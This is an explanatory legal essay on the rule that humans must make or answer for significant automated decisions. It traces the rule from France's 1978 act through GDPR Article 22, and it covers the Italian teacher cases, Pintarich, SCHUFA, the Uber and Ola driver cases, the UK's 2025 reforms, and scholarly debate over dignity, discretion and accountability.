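# Keeping the Final Decision Human: Non-Delegation, Transparency and Auditability in AI Regulation

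## What the principle says and where it came from

In AI regulation, the non-delegation principle is the rule that a person, not an AI system, must make or answer for the final decision. Legislators apply it chiefly to decisions that seriously affect someone's life, as when a court passes sentence or a public authority assigns jobs. Two further demands usually come with it. Transparency means giving officials, affected people or the public usable information about a system's existence, its logic and its role in a decision. Auditability means keeping records that let someone else reconstruct and test how the decision was made. The principle is older than the machine-learning systems regulators now apply it to. France enacted a version in 1978, and the European Union's rules on automated decisions derive from that text. A dispute about Italian schoolteachers shows how these demands depend on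 one another.

### The Italian teacher cases

In 2015 Italy's education ministry began hiring teachers in bulk under Law 107 of that year. A computer program assigned the recruits to subjects, school levels and provinces, and the teachers could not find out how it worked. One group, from the hiring lists of the province of Bari, had asked for upper secondary schools but received offers in lower secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and in provinces far from home. Within weeks, in the next hiring phase, lower-ranked colleagues got posts in their own province and preferred subject. This looked unlawful, because Law 107 required the ministry to work through each recruit's preferred provinces in order. The teachers sued, complaining among other things that no official had assessed any individual case.

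The teachers lost at first instance in 2016. On appeal, Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (Council of State), first ordered the ministry to look for suitable local posts without relying on the software, and the ministry did so. The court then ruled for the teachers in *Sentenza 8 aprile 2019, n. 2270* (2019). The judges did not object to automation itself. They thought a program that leads directly to the final decision should be encouraged where an authority must sort large numbers of applications on verifiable facts and the law leaves it no discretion. In their view, such a program saves time and prevents negligence or bad faith by officials.

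They attached conditions, however. An algorithm of this kind is still a general administrative rule, written by people and expressed in mathematics. Software has no discretion, so the authority must make every choice when it designs the tool and must provide a definite answer even for improbable cases. The rule must also be "knowable", which means that people can find out who wrote the program, how they developed it, what priorities it assigns and which data it treats as relevant. It must come with an explanation that translates the technical formula into a legal rule citizens and judges can read. A court must be able to review all of this. In the Bari case, nobody could work out why better-ranked candidates had fared worse, and the Consiglio di Stato held that this was enough to invalidate the procedure.

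The second case arose from a national round of transfers in 2016. Teachers hired in the last phase of the recruitment plan were moved to distant provinces although posts were open in the ones they had chosen. The administrative court of Lazio ruled for them in 2018, partly because the ministry had handed the whole procedure to an unknown algorithm. The court also objected to automation itself. Carloni (2020), in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, quotes a September 2019 ruling in which it still held that computer procedures, even perfect ones, could never replace an inquiry by a human official. The ministry appealed the 2018 ruling, arguing that the algorithm simply put its own directives into mathematical form.

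The ministry lost again, but on different grounds. In the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the judges went further towards automation than they had in April. They saw no reason to confine algorithms to acts that involve no discretion, since discretionary acts, especially technical ones, could benefit too. In return they set three conditions, which they drew mainly from the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in application since 2018:

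- **Knowability.** Everyone has a right to know that an automated decision process concerns them, and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
- **Non-exclusivity.** A decision that has legal effects for a person, or affects them significantly, may not rest on the algorithm alone. The process must include a human contribution able to check, validate or refute the automatic result.
- **Non-discrimination.** Even an intelligible algorithm that is not the sole basis of a decision must not discriminate, and the people who run it must correct faulty input data.

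Software companies could not invoke confidentiality to avoid the first of these conditions. The judges reasoned that by supplying tools for the exercise of public power, the companies had accepted the transparency that goes with it. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) point out in *Italy* that Parliament has since written non-exclusivity into Law 132 of 2025.

### Why a human check needs a knowable system

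The transfer case was decided on knowability, although non-exclusivity has attracted much of the attention. The Consiglio di Stato condemned the method as a whole because no one could reconstruct how the program had allocated the posts, whereas in the Bari case the teachers had been able to point to particular breaches of Law 107. The judges did not ask whether an official had signed the list of transfers. The ministry had assumed that whatever the algorithm did was lawful, but the court held that the ministry must prove this on technical grounds, at least by showing what instructions it had given and how the program carried them out.

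Transparency in this sense is owed to the public authority as much as to the citizen. The law gives a particular authority the power to decide, and the judges required that authority to be able to verify the logic and lawfulness of the result. Otherwise, no one can attribute the decision to the authority and hold it responsible.

Suppose the ministry had required an official to approve each transfer at the end of the process. Without knowing how the program weighed rank against preference, the official could not have judged whether its output was right. Carloni has this situation in mind when he counts decisions as algorithmic even if an official takes part, so long as the official cannot revise the machine's reasoning, as well as those with no official involved. Transparency also depends on human control, since a teacher who receives a perfect explanation of a mistaken transfer gains little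 if nobody has the authority to change it.

It is less clear how much human involvement the Italian rule requires. The December judgment repeats the earlier praise for procedures that lead directly to a final decision, but a few pages later it requires a human contribution to every significant decision. Carloni reads this requirement as looser than the GDPR's, because a person may satisfy it merely by validating and controlling an outcome that the machine has already produced. On that reading the two passages are compatible, but the human part can shrink to a check after the fact. The Italian wording is stricter in another respect, because the GDPR allows exceptions to its rule and the judges did not mention them.

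### From the French act of 1978 to the GDPR

The rule that the Italian judges found in European law originated in France. Lanna's *France* (2026) traces the country's first standards for public algorithms to the data protection act of January 1978. The act followed a scandal over SAFARI, a government project to link the state's records on every citizen through a single identifier. According to Djeffal's *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (2020), the government's 1976 bill barred courts and administrations from basing an assessment of human behaviour solely on automated processing. Fully automated decisions were still mostly hypothetical, but the legislators had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States.

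Parliament extended the bill to private decisions and tightened it for the courts. In the translation approved by the French justice ministry, *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978) barred any judicial decision "involving an appraisal of human conduct" from resting on automatic processing of data describing "the profile or personality of the person concerned". A "governmental or private decision" could not rest "solely" on such processing. A bank or welfare office could therefore take a computer profile into account if the decision also rested on something else, but a judge could not base a decision on one even in part. The parliamentary committee behind the change wanted to keep judicial decisions "certainly fallible, but essentially human", as Celeste and De Gregorio translate the phrase in *Digital Humanism*.

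The next section of the act entitled any person "to know and to dispute the data and logic used in automatic processing" when someone relied on the results against them. From the start, then, forty-one years before the Italian judgments, the law paired human decisions with a right to know how the system worked. The ban was narrow by present standards. It covered only appraisals of conduct that involved profiles, so it apparently did not apply to a program that calculated a pension from years of service.

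Other lawmakers did not follow at once. The 1980 privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) contained no rule on automated decisions. Neither did the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection, although its explanatory report acknowledged that many decisions about individuals relied on computer files. Celeste and De Gregorio hold that France was the only European country with such a rule before 1995, while Djeffal says only that very few states had one. All three trace the European rule to the French text.

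The resemblance is plainest in the draft directive that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in 1990. It gave people a right not to be subject to an administrative or private decision assessing their conduct on the "sole basis" of an automatic profile, nearly the French formula. The text changed a good deal over five years of negotiation. As adopted, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive covered any decision that had legal effects for a person or significantly affected them, if it rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as work performance, creditworthiness or reliability. It allowed such decisions in connection with a contract if the decision granted the person's request or if safeguards let them put their point of view. It also allowed them where a statute authorised the decision and protected the person's legitimate interests.

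In Article 15, France's flat prohibition became what Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, called a "qualified right", which he found difficult to interpret. The special rule for courts was also dropped, because Article 15 applied based on a decision's effect, not on who made it. France kept its own rule for courts, and Celeste and De Gregorio report that the French act, as amended in 2019, still bars judges from relying even partly on automated processing that evaluates someone's personality.

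In 1992 the Commission justified the rule by warning that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. That warning concerns people who defer to machines, but the word "solely" limits the right to cases in which no person decides. During the drafting of the GDPR, the European Parliament tried to close this gap by proposing to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, as Djeffal records. The final text of Article 22, which replaced Article 15, went back to "solely". A decision is solely automated if it is reached without meaningful human involvement, so the article's scope depends heavily on what counts as meaningful.

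The Council of Europe added its own rule when it modernised Convention 108 in 2018. Article 9 gives a person the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This guarantees a hearing more clearly than a human decision-maker. When Djeffal wrote in 2020, the modernised text did not yet bind any state, but he found versions of the rule well beyond the EU. Morocco and Senegal had copied the French distinction between courts and other decision-makers.

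### Decisions, recommendations and the place of the human

All these texts rely on a distinction between a decision and the material used to make it. The final decision is the step that fixes the outcome for the person affected. A score, ranking or recommendation comes before it and leaves the outcome open. The Italian ministry's program made final decisions because its output was the assignment itself. If it had produced a proposed list for officials to amend, the same code would have been making recommendations. Another Consiglio di Stato ruling, no. 4857, likewise distinguishes an algorithmic decision from an algorithm that only supports decisions left strictly to people. *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (Benelli, 2025) quotes the passage.

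An authority can gain a good deal if its system counts as only making recommendations, since a rule about solely automated decisions does not cover a genuine recommendation. Some duties apply in both cases. The French rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), explains that France's 2016 Law for a Digital Republic applies whenever an agency uses an algorithm to "make or help make" an individual administrative decision.

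Engineers and lawyers describe a human's role in automated decisions as "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human in the loop must act before each decision takes effect, as when an official approves every transfer. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in, as when a supervisor halts a run of transfers that is going wrong. The Consiglio di Stato used "in the loop" more loosely, for any process in which the machine must interact with a human to produce its result.

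In practice, a system can also be transparent without being auditable, or the reverse. The ministry could have published its allocation rules in full but kept no record of the data it entered for a given teacher. She would have known how the system was supposed to work, but no one could have tested whether it worked that way for her. Alternatively, the ministry could have logged every step but shown the logs to no one.

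Laws keep a person in charge in different ways. A legislature can forbid the machine to decide, as France did for its courts in 1978. It can let the system run but require that people be able to understand, override and stop it, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Or it can accept the automated decision and give the person affected a right to human review afterwards, as the GDPR does for many of the solely automated decisions it permits. If a program mistakenly posts a teacher hundreds of kilometres away, under a prohibition she stays where she is until an official decides to move her. Under an oversight requirement, the transfer goes ahead unless a supervisor notices the error and stops it. With a right of review, she may have to move first and contest the posting from there.

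## The reasons for reserving the last word to a person, and the objections

Each of these arrangements puts a person into a process that a program could complete alone, even where the program is usually right. Lawyers give four main reasons for this: judging people by machine offends their dignity, officials have no authority to give their powers away, some choices need human judgement, and someone must answer for the result. Critics reply that people judge badly too, so the case for a human decision depends largely on whether these reasons still hold when a program makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces.

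### Dignity

Celeste and De Gregorio defend Article 22 of the GDPR in the name of what they call "digital humanism". Article 22 does not mention dignity, so they look for its purpose in Europe's constitutions. They assume that human lives are too varied and unpredictable for any machine to understand completely. A machine that decides alone uses only what data can capture about a life, which in their view turns the person into an object. They recall that the concentration camps reduced people to serial numbers, and that Europeans wrote dignity into their constitutions after the war. They take their motto from the constitution of the German city-state of Bremen, which ranks the human being above technology and machines. They conclude that efficiency should give way when a decision seriously affects someone.

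Celeste and De Gregorio imagine a future machine that understands 99.9 per cent of human nature, and they want the law to protect the other 0.1 per cent. This is a weak argument about accuracy, because an official who has twenty minutes to read a file understands far less of a person than that. They also call people inefficient and irrational, and admit that human involvement costs money and does not in itself remove bias. Their argument therefore has to rest on people's status, which entitles them to judgement by another person whether or not that judgement is better.

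The American law professor Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that people treat one another with more respect than a machine would. Welfare offices and criminal courts deal with people quickly. A claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes her, and an impersonal program could spare her that. Huq also mentions a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked aircraft, because the law treated people as objects. The defence minister would have given the order to shoot, so giving a person the last word does not guarantee dignity.

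Defenders can answer that humiliating offices need reform, and that a claimant treated with contempt at least has someone to reproach. Huq suspects that the wish to deal with a human is only a habit, and that today's children may come to find machine decisions ordinary. He may be right, but a legislature has to deal with what people experience as disrespect now. If the dignity argument rests on that experience, it depends on attitudes that can change, which is a less secure basis than Celeste and De Gregorio want.

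### Legal authority

The argument from legal authority concerns who holds a power, regardless of how the person affected feels about its use. It rests on the legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it further. If a parliament empowers a particular official to cancel debts, it has chosen that official's judgement and place in the chain of responsibility. She may not pass the power to a colleague or a contractor unless the statute allows it, expressly or by implication. On this argument, she may not pass it to a computer program either.

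Government could not function if the maxim were applied strictly, because statutes give ministers far more decisions than they could make themselves. The English Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). An assistant secretary had requisitioned a food company's factory during the war, and the company objected that the people named in the regulations had never considered the matter. Lord Greene held that ministers had too many duties to attend to each one personally, so when a civil servant acts in the minister's name, the law treats the decision as the minister's own rather than a delegated one. The minister answers to Parliament for it.

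It is uncertain whether the Carltona principle extends to software. The practical need is the same, since a department can no more examine a million claims by hand than a minister can. But Lord Greene also assumed that the minister would choose an official senior enough for the work. A minister can answer to Parliament for choosing a bad program, but the program holds no office and cannot take responsibility itself. An agency can avoid the question by treating software as a tool that an official uses to decide, like a calculator. Otherwise it can ask for legislation like Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which lets computer programs make decisions that count as the agency's own.

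An Australian tax dispute shows how awkward the question becomes without such a law. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the Office to cancel the interest. The statute gives that power to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner. An officer in Hobart, Mr Celantano, could use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. He had authority to cancel all the interest, but wrongly believed that a more senior colleague had to approve anything above A$75,000.

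After speaking to Pintarich and the accountant, Celantano entered some details into a system that generated letters from templates. He did not read the letter before it went out. It told Pintarich that the Office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The Office later told him it had issued the letter in error, and it cancelled only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the Office had already used its power in his favour and could not use it again.

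In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges of the Federal Court of Australia ruled for the Australian Taxation Office. They agreed with Pintarich about the natural meaning of the Office's letter to him, but held that a decision to cancel interest needs "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. Celantano, the tax officer, had made up his mind about the payment date but not about the interest, so there was no decision about the interest for the letter to communicate. The two judges acknowledged that this might seem unfair, but thought such a case unlikely to arise very often.

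Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that officials usually decide by a mental process, but he thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter and signs it without checking, though it has come back with a mistake. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October because it had too little prospect of success. The Tax Office has since endorsed the majority's test, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*.

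Requiring a human mind let the agency in this case disown a letter that its own system had produced, and left the taxpayer to pay for an error he had no means of noticing, even though such a test appears to protect citizens. The case is a limited precedent for AI because it involved a letter template and the majority accepted that their test might not suit every issue. The test is most convincing where the statute requires the decision-maker to form a view. The tax law allowed the Commissioner to cancel this kind of interest only if "satisfied" of matters such as special circumstances that made cancelling it fair and reasonable, and Celantano had formed no view on any of them.

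A parliament can remove this argument with one clause, as Australia's did for business names. The argument is therefore a weak reason to keep people in charge forever, but it still leaves the decision to remove them to parliament. The Spanish administrative lawyer Juli Ponce Solé (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, adapts a slogan of the American Revolution to "No Automation Without Representation". He wants elected representatives, not the agency that stands to save money, to set the limits and procedures for automation, though he does not think every new system needs its own statute.

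### Discretion and the *reserva de humanidad*

Ponce Solé also thinks the legislature should normally refuse to let machines exercise some powers. He calls this area a *reserva de humanidad*, a sphere reserved to humans. Spanish law already reserves certain public powers to career civil servants, whose secure status helps them resist pressure from politicians and private interests. By analogy, he would reserve to people the choices that machines lack the right qualities to make.

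Ponce Solé bases his limits on automation on a standard distinction in administrative law. Some powers are bound (*regladas*), so the law fixes the result once the official has the facts, as with a pension calculated from years of service. Others are discretionary, so the authority chooses between lawful options on political, economic, technical or other non-legal grounds, as with a fund for families in hardship. He would allow full automation of bound powers, unless the person has a right to a hearing first. He would rule it out for discretionary powers unless a statute expressly provides otherwise and justifies the exception. Officials could use AI as an aid in either case. Germany and Catalonia have enacted similar limits.

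Ponce Solé's reasons for reserving the decision to a person vary with the type of software. A program with fixed rules settles the choice before anyone has looked at the case. English lawyers call this fettering a discretion, and their courts forbid an official with a discretionary power to ignore what an applicant says. Ponce Solé finds the same idea in a 2015 judgment of the Spanish Supreme Court. The court annulled the part of a government decree that changed the prices of some medicines automatically according to a single parameter, although the statute gave officials discretion.

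Machine-learning systems find patterns in past data instead of following rules of this kind, but Ponce Solé objects that they have no empathy. He defines empathy as the capacity to understand another person's situation and distinguishes it from sympathy or favouritism. He reads the EU right to good administration as requiring officials to weigh every relevant factor, including poverty, disability and honest mistakes. Machines can imitate empathy, but they do not fall ill, grow old or die. He also argues that opaque systems cannot give the reasons the law requires for a discretionary decision, and that machines cannot form conjectures from experience and common sense.

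He retells a military episode that illustrates that last ability. On 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet warning centre reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm and did not act on it. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only a handful of missiles.

Ponce Solé names two Spanish colleagues who disagree with him, Gamero and Huergo. Gamero sees no objection in principle to automating discretion. In his view, discretion lets an authority adapt to circumstances, and it can do so by designing an algorithm if that is the best way to act in the field. Huergo thinks statistical systems make sense precisely where the law leaves a margin of discretion. The Italian Consiglio di Stato took a similar view in December 2019. But designers can provide only for the kinds of case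 they foresee, and legislatures grant discretion partly so that authorities can deal with unforeseen ones.

Parts of Ponce Solé's case are now out of date. He based it on the technology of 2023, and he left open whether machines might one day acquire real empathy. AI models now form and test hypotheses in research, so an inability to conjecture no longer separates them from people. They may still lack feelings, but good administration requires only that an official take hardship into account. A system that recognised hardship reliably might do this better than a tired official. His argument is stronger where an authority must choose between aims. A system cannot learn from past files how far one family's hardship should count against the needs of others on the waiting list, because those files show only what earlier officials chose.

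### Someone to answer for the result

Celeste and De Gregorio report that the French parliamentary committee that rewrote the 1976 data protection bill held that people should not escape their responsibilities, especially the responsibility to judge others. The argument from accountability rests on the assumption that anyone with power over others must be able to explain its use and face consequences for its abuse. A program cannot resign or appear before a tribunal, so a person must be able to. Ponce Solé cites the legal scholar McCann, who expects that if machines exercise discretion for officials, the officials will hide behind them.

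The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how keeping a human in the loop can undermine accountability. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which shields the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on the control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

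An official who must approve several hundred automated transfers a day is in a similar position. Her signature makes her the person to blame, though she did not choose the program and has no time to test its output. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that such policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their systems do.

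The law can still demand accountability if Elish is right, but the objection affects whom it should hold to account. Responsibility has to follow control, so someone can fairly answer for a case if they can examine it and change its outcome. If nobody handling the case can do that, the people who bought, configured and tested the system should answer for it. In Pintarich's case, responsibility and control lay with different parties. Celantano had legal authority but did not control the wording of the letter, while the Office controlled the templates and avoided the consequences. This reasoning supports the part of the non-delegation principle that requires a person to answer for a decision, but it does not show that a person must make each decision.

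### The case against a right to a human decision

Huq examines every justification he can find for a right to a human decision, including dignity, and concludes that none supports a general right. He first questions the contrast between people and machines. People choose a system's objective and data, so human decisions already shape every result. In practice, a right to a human decision adds a person who steps in after the machine has finished. Huq limits his case to decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on bail and welfare claims, which excludes most trials.

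In that field, Huq argues, machine learning will often make fewer errors than people, counting both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. He cites Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016), who found that about 20 per cent of defendants released after arraignment for domestic violence offended again, and estimated that decisions guided by a model could halve that figure. Huq acknowledges that other researchers dispute whether anyone can predict violence by individuals. He also sees a serious wrong where errors fall more heavily on one race, but he does not think a more error-prone human decision-maker would put it right.

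The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that this was wrong, but points out that if people reviewed every result, they would correct some errors and introduce others. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a Psyche essay for general readers, he imagines that most appeals against school grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved low marks. If the reviewers grant these appeals, the grades become less accurate overall.

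Huq's main historical example is American sentencing. Federal judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some districts, and some researchers also found wider racial disparities. This suggests, but does not prove, that the judges' discretion made sentences worse. Huq notes that nobody can call a disparity unwarranted without a view of what punishment is for, and a rigid guideline can also be uniformly too harsh.

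Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. People could go to court to demand that a system perform well as a whole, with due process, privacy and non-discrimination built into it. Taylor would then be entitled to a sound system rather than a particular official's attention. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a review of the article in The Regulatory Review, describes the idea as a right to better decisions, whether from people or machines. The reviewer expects that the public may in time demand decisions by AI. A companion post on the blog Notice & Comment adds that one must always ask whether a given automated system is in fact better.

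Huq does leave some room for people, for instance when the state assigns blame. Suppose a state fined everyone in a group because nine in ten of its members cheat on their taxes. Members would gain nothing by being honest, so the fine would deter nobody. A penalty for past conduct therefore needs evidence that depends on what the individual did, while a forecast for a bail hearing does not. Huq also grants that human involvement slows the state down, which can be desirable. If keeping people in charge of lethal drones led to fewer strikes without seriously harming a war effort, he thinks one might speak of an obligation to keep them there. He treats this as a matter of institutional design rather than an individual right.

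Cary Coglianese and David Lehr reach a compatible conclusion from existing American law in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). The US constitutional "nondelegation doctrine", which differs from the non-delegation principle in AI regulation, limits how far Congress may hand lawmaking power to others and requires it to give them an "intelligible principle" as guidance. Coglianese and Lehr argue that machine learning can satisfy this requirement because such a system cannot run until people have stated its objective in precise mathematical terms. They see an algorithm as more like a measuring instrument than a rival official. For individual decisions, American courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government of further safeguards, and an accurate algorithm can do well on that test. Nicholas Caputo (2025) also draws on administrative law for a framework on when to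 delegate governance tasks to AI. That body of law is relevant because legislatures have long had to control expert agencies that know more than they do.

The weak point in Coglianese and Lehr's argument is that it holds only where people have set an objective that matches what the law requires. A legislature may ask for decisions that are "fair and reasonable", as the Australian tax statute does, and no formula is plainly equivalent to that. Designers then substitute something measurable, such as new arrests for new crimes. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object to the claim that human failings justify machine decisions, arguing that automated systems rely too heavily on what people can quantify and that this changes the nature of the decision. If they are right, comparing error rates can mislead, because the official and the program are not making the same decision.

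### If the system were more accurate than any official

Suppose that a program did answer the right question, and decided bail with fewer errors than any judge. The claim that people must check each case because machines make mistakes would then fail. If reviewers add more errors than they remove, concern about error is a reason to leave them out. Celeste and De Gregorio's point about the complexity of human lives would also fail, so far as it concerns understanding. Taylor's complaint would still partly hold, because a low average error rate does not help a person whose file contains someone else's record, and she may be the only one who knows it. She needs a way to correct the facts, though the law could provide one without giving a person the last word on every application.

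The argument from legal authority holds however accurate a program is, because the program has no more right to exercise a judge's powers than an equally capable private citizen has. This objection applies until the legislature changes the law.

The argument from discretion still holds in part. A program may be best at predicting whether a defendant will abscond. But people must decide how great a risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted, because that is a choice about liberty and public safety, and accuracy has no bearing on it. They could decide once, by setting a single threshold for all defendants, if they are willing to give up exceptions. Accountability can likewise shift from the judge who signs an order to the officials who set the threshold and monitor the results.

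So only the dignity argument based on a person's status requires a human decision-maker in every case, however good the program is. Its defenders then have to say how many more wrongful jailings they would accept to keep a human judge.

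## When a machine's output counts as the decision

Few legislatures require a human decision-maker in every case, as the dignity argument would. Most rules apply only where no person has really decided, so someone first has to establish whether the machine decided or merely advised. That can be hard to tell in ordinary office work. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and software ranks them by how well it expects them to perform. A recruiter keeps the top 50 and rejects the other 150, so the software's ranking determines who is rejected even though she issues the rejections. The EU, the UK, California and Colorado would each treat this case differently.

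### The conditions and exceptions in Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

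Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision can be "solely" automated even if a person handled the case. Otherwise, a company could escape Article 22 by paying a clerk to confirm every result. The authorities wrote that a company cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement". For a decision to fall outside Article 22, someone with the authority and competence to change it must review it and consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a computer's profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

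The third condition excludes trivial matters. A decision has legal effects if, for example, it cancels a contract or refuses someone a social benefit or citizenship. The authorities count a decision as similarly significant if it seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, such as by denying them a loan, a university place or a job. A film recommendation would not normally qualify.

Even when all three conditions hold, Article 22(2) allows the decision in three situations:

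- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

"Necessary" means more than convenient. The authorities give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot find suitable candidates without first sifting the applications automatically. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025.

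### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

These conditions are easiest to apply when the same organisation runs the program and deals with the person, but in credit scoring two organisations share the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data to predict how likely people are to repay a debt, and supplies the prediction to banks as a score. A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the proceedings, after SCHUFA gave it a poor assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA for information about her data and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in general terms. It refused to reveal the factors it used and their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

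OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The judges applied each of the three conditions for such a decision to the moment when SCHUFA calculates the score. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculated score. The processing was automated because SCHUFA's computers produced the score by profiling. The effects were serious enough because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a low score leads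 a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". All three conditions were therefore met before the bank considered the application, even if a bank employee later signed the refusal.

The judgment closed a gap in legal protection. If the score had counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA, because SCHUFA does not refuse loans. The bank does, but it usually cannot explain a score that another company calculated by a secret method. OQ would therefore have been unable to get the explanation she was legally entitled to.

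The CJEU also settled an old dispute over the word "right" in Article 22(1) by holding that the provision is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if the person affected never objects. Credit agencies therefore need one of the three exceptions whenever lenders rely heavily on their scores. The CJEU shared the Wiesbaden court's doubts about Germany's provision on scoring but left that court to decide whether it was a valid exception.

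The test is harder to apply outside the facts of this case. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for legal scholars, points out that the CJEU relied on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could be a decision when a bank follows it automatically, but only information when a bank weighs it against payslips and account records. SCHUFA has to know how each bank uses the score to tell which it is, because it cannot find this out by examining its own software. The judges did not say how often a lender must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it, so it is unclear whether the test covers a bank that departs from the score in a third of cases.

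### Uber, Ola and the token reviewer

Because the CJEU treated the score itself as the decision, it did not have to assess the role of the bank's staff. Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had decided a case in which employees of the ride-hailing company Uber were supposed to provide the human involvement. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in the UK and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had investigated. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021 and held that the closures were not solely automated.

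The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on 4 April 2023. It described the human contribution as not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and applied Article 22 to the closures. The closures significantly affected the drivers because they could not earn money through Uber without an account.

The drivers could not have known how carefully anyone at Uber had reviewed their cases. Only Uber could show that, and it failed to satisfy the court. A company that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did, not just the name of the team that did the work.

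The parallel cases against Ola, a rival of Uber, concerned decisions made without human intervention. In 2021 the District Court held that Ola's system made an automated decision when it deducted money from drivers' earnings. On appeal in 2023, the judges ordered Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in allocating work. One missed ride costs a driver very little, but a system that keeps sending the better rides to others can reduce a driver's income just as a formal penalty does. If courts looked at each allocation separately, most management of this kind would not meet the condition of significant effect.

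### The UK: meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament wrote into the statute the test that the EU authorities had derived from the word "solely". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

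The Act does not define "meaningful", and Article 22A does not specify how much time, information or authority the person must have. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), argues that human review must be more than "a token gesture" and should be timely and competent. The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a consultation on updated guidance on 31 March 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

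Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that list cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Such regulations could give companies the certainty they lack under SCHUFA, but they could also let a government declare that a brief check is enough in a field where a court would have called it symbolic.

The larger change is to the rules for solely automated decisions. The old Article 22 prohibited them unless an exception applied. The new articles generally permit them, as long as the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions remain for sensitive data. Organisations also may not make solely automated decisions if they process the data under Article 6(1)(ea), a legal ground the UK added to its version of the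 GDPR.

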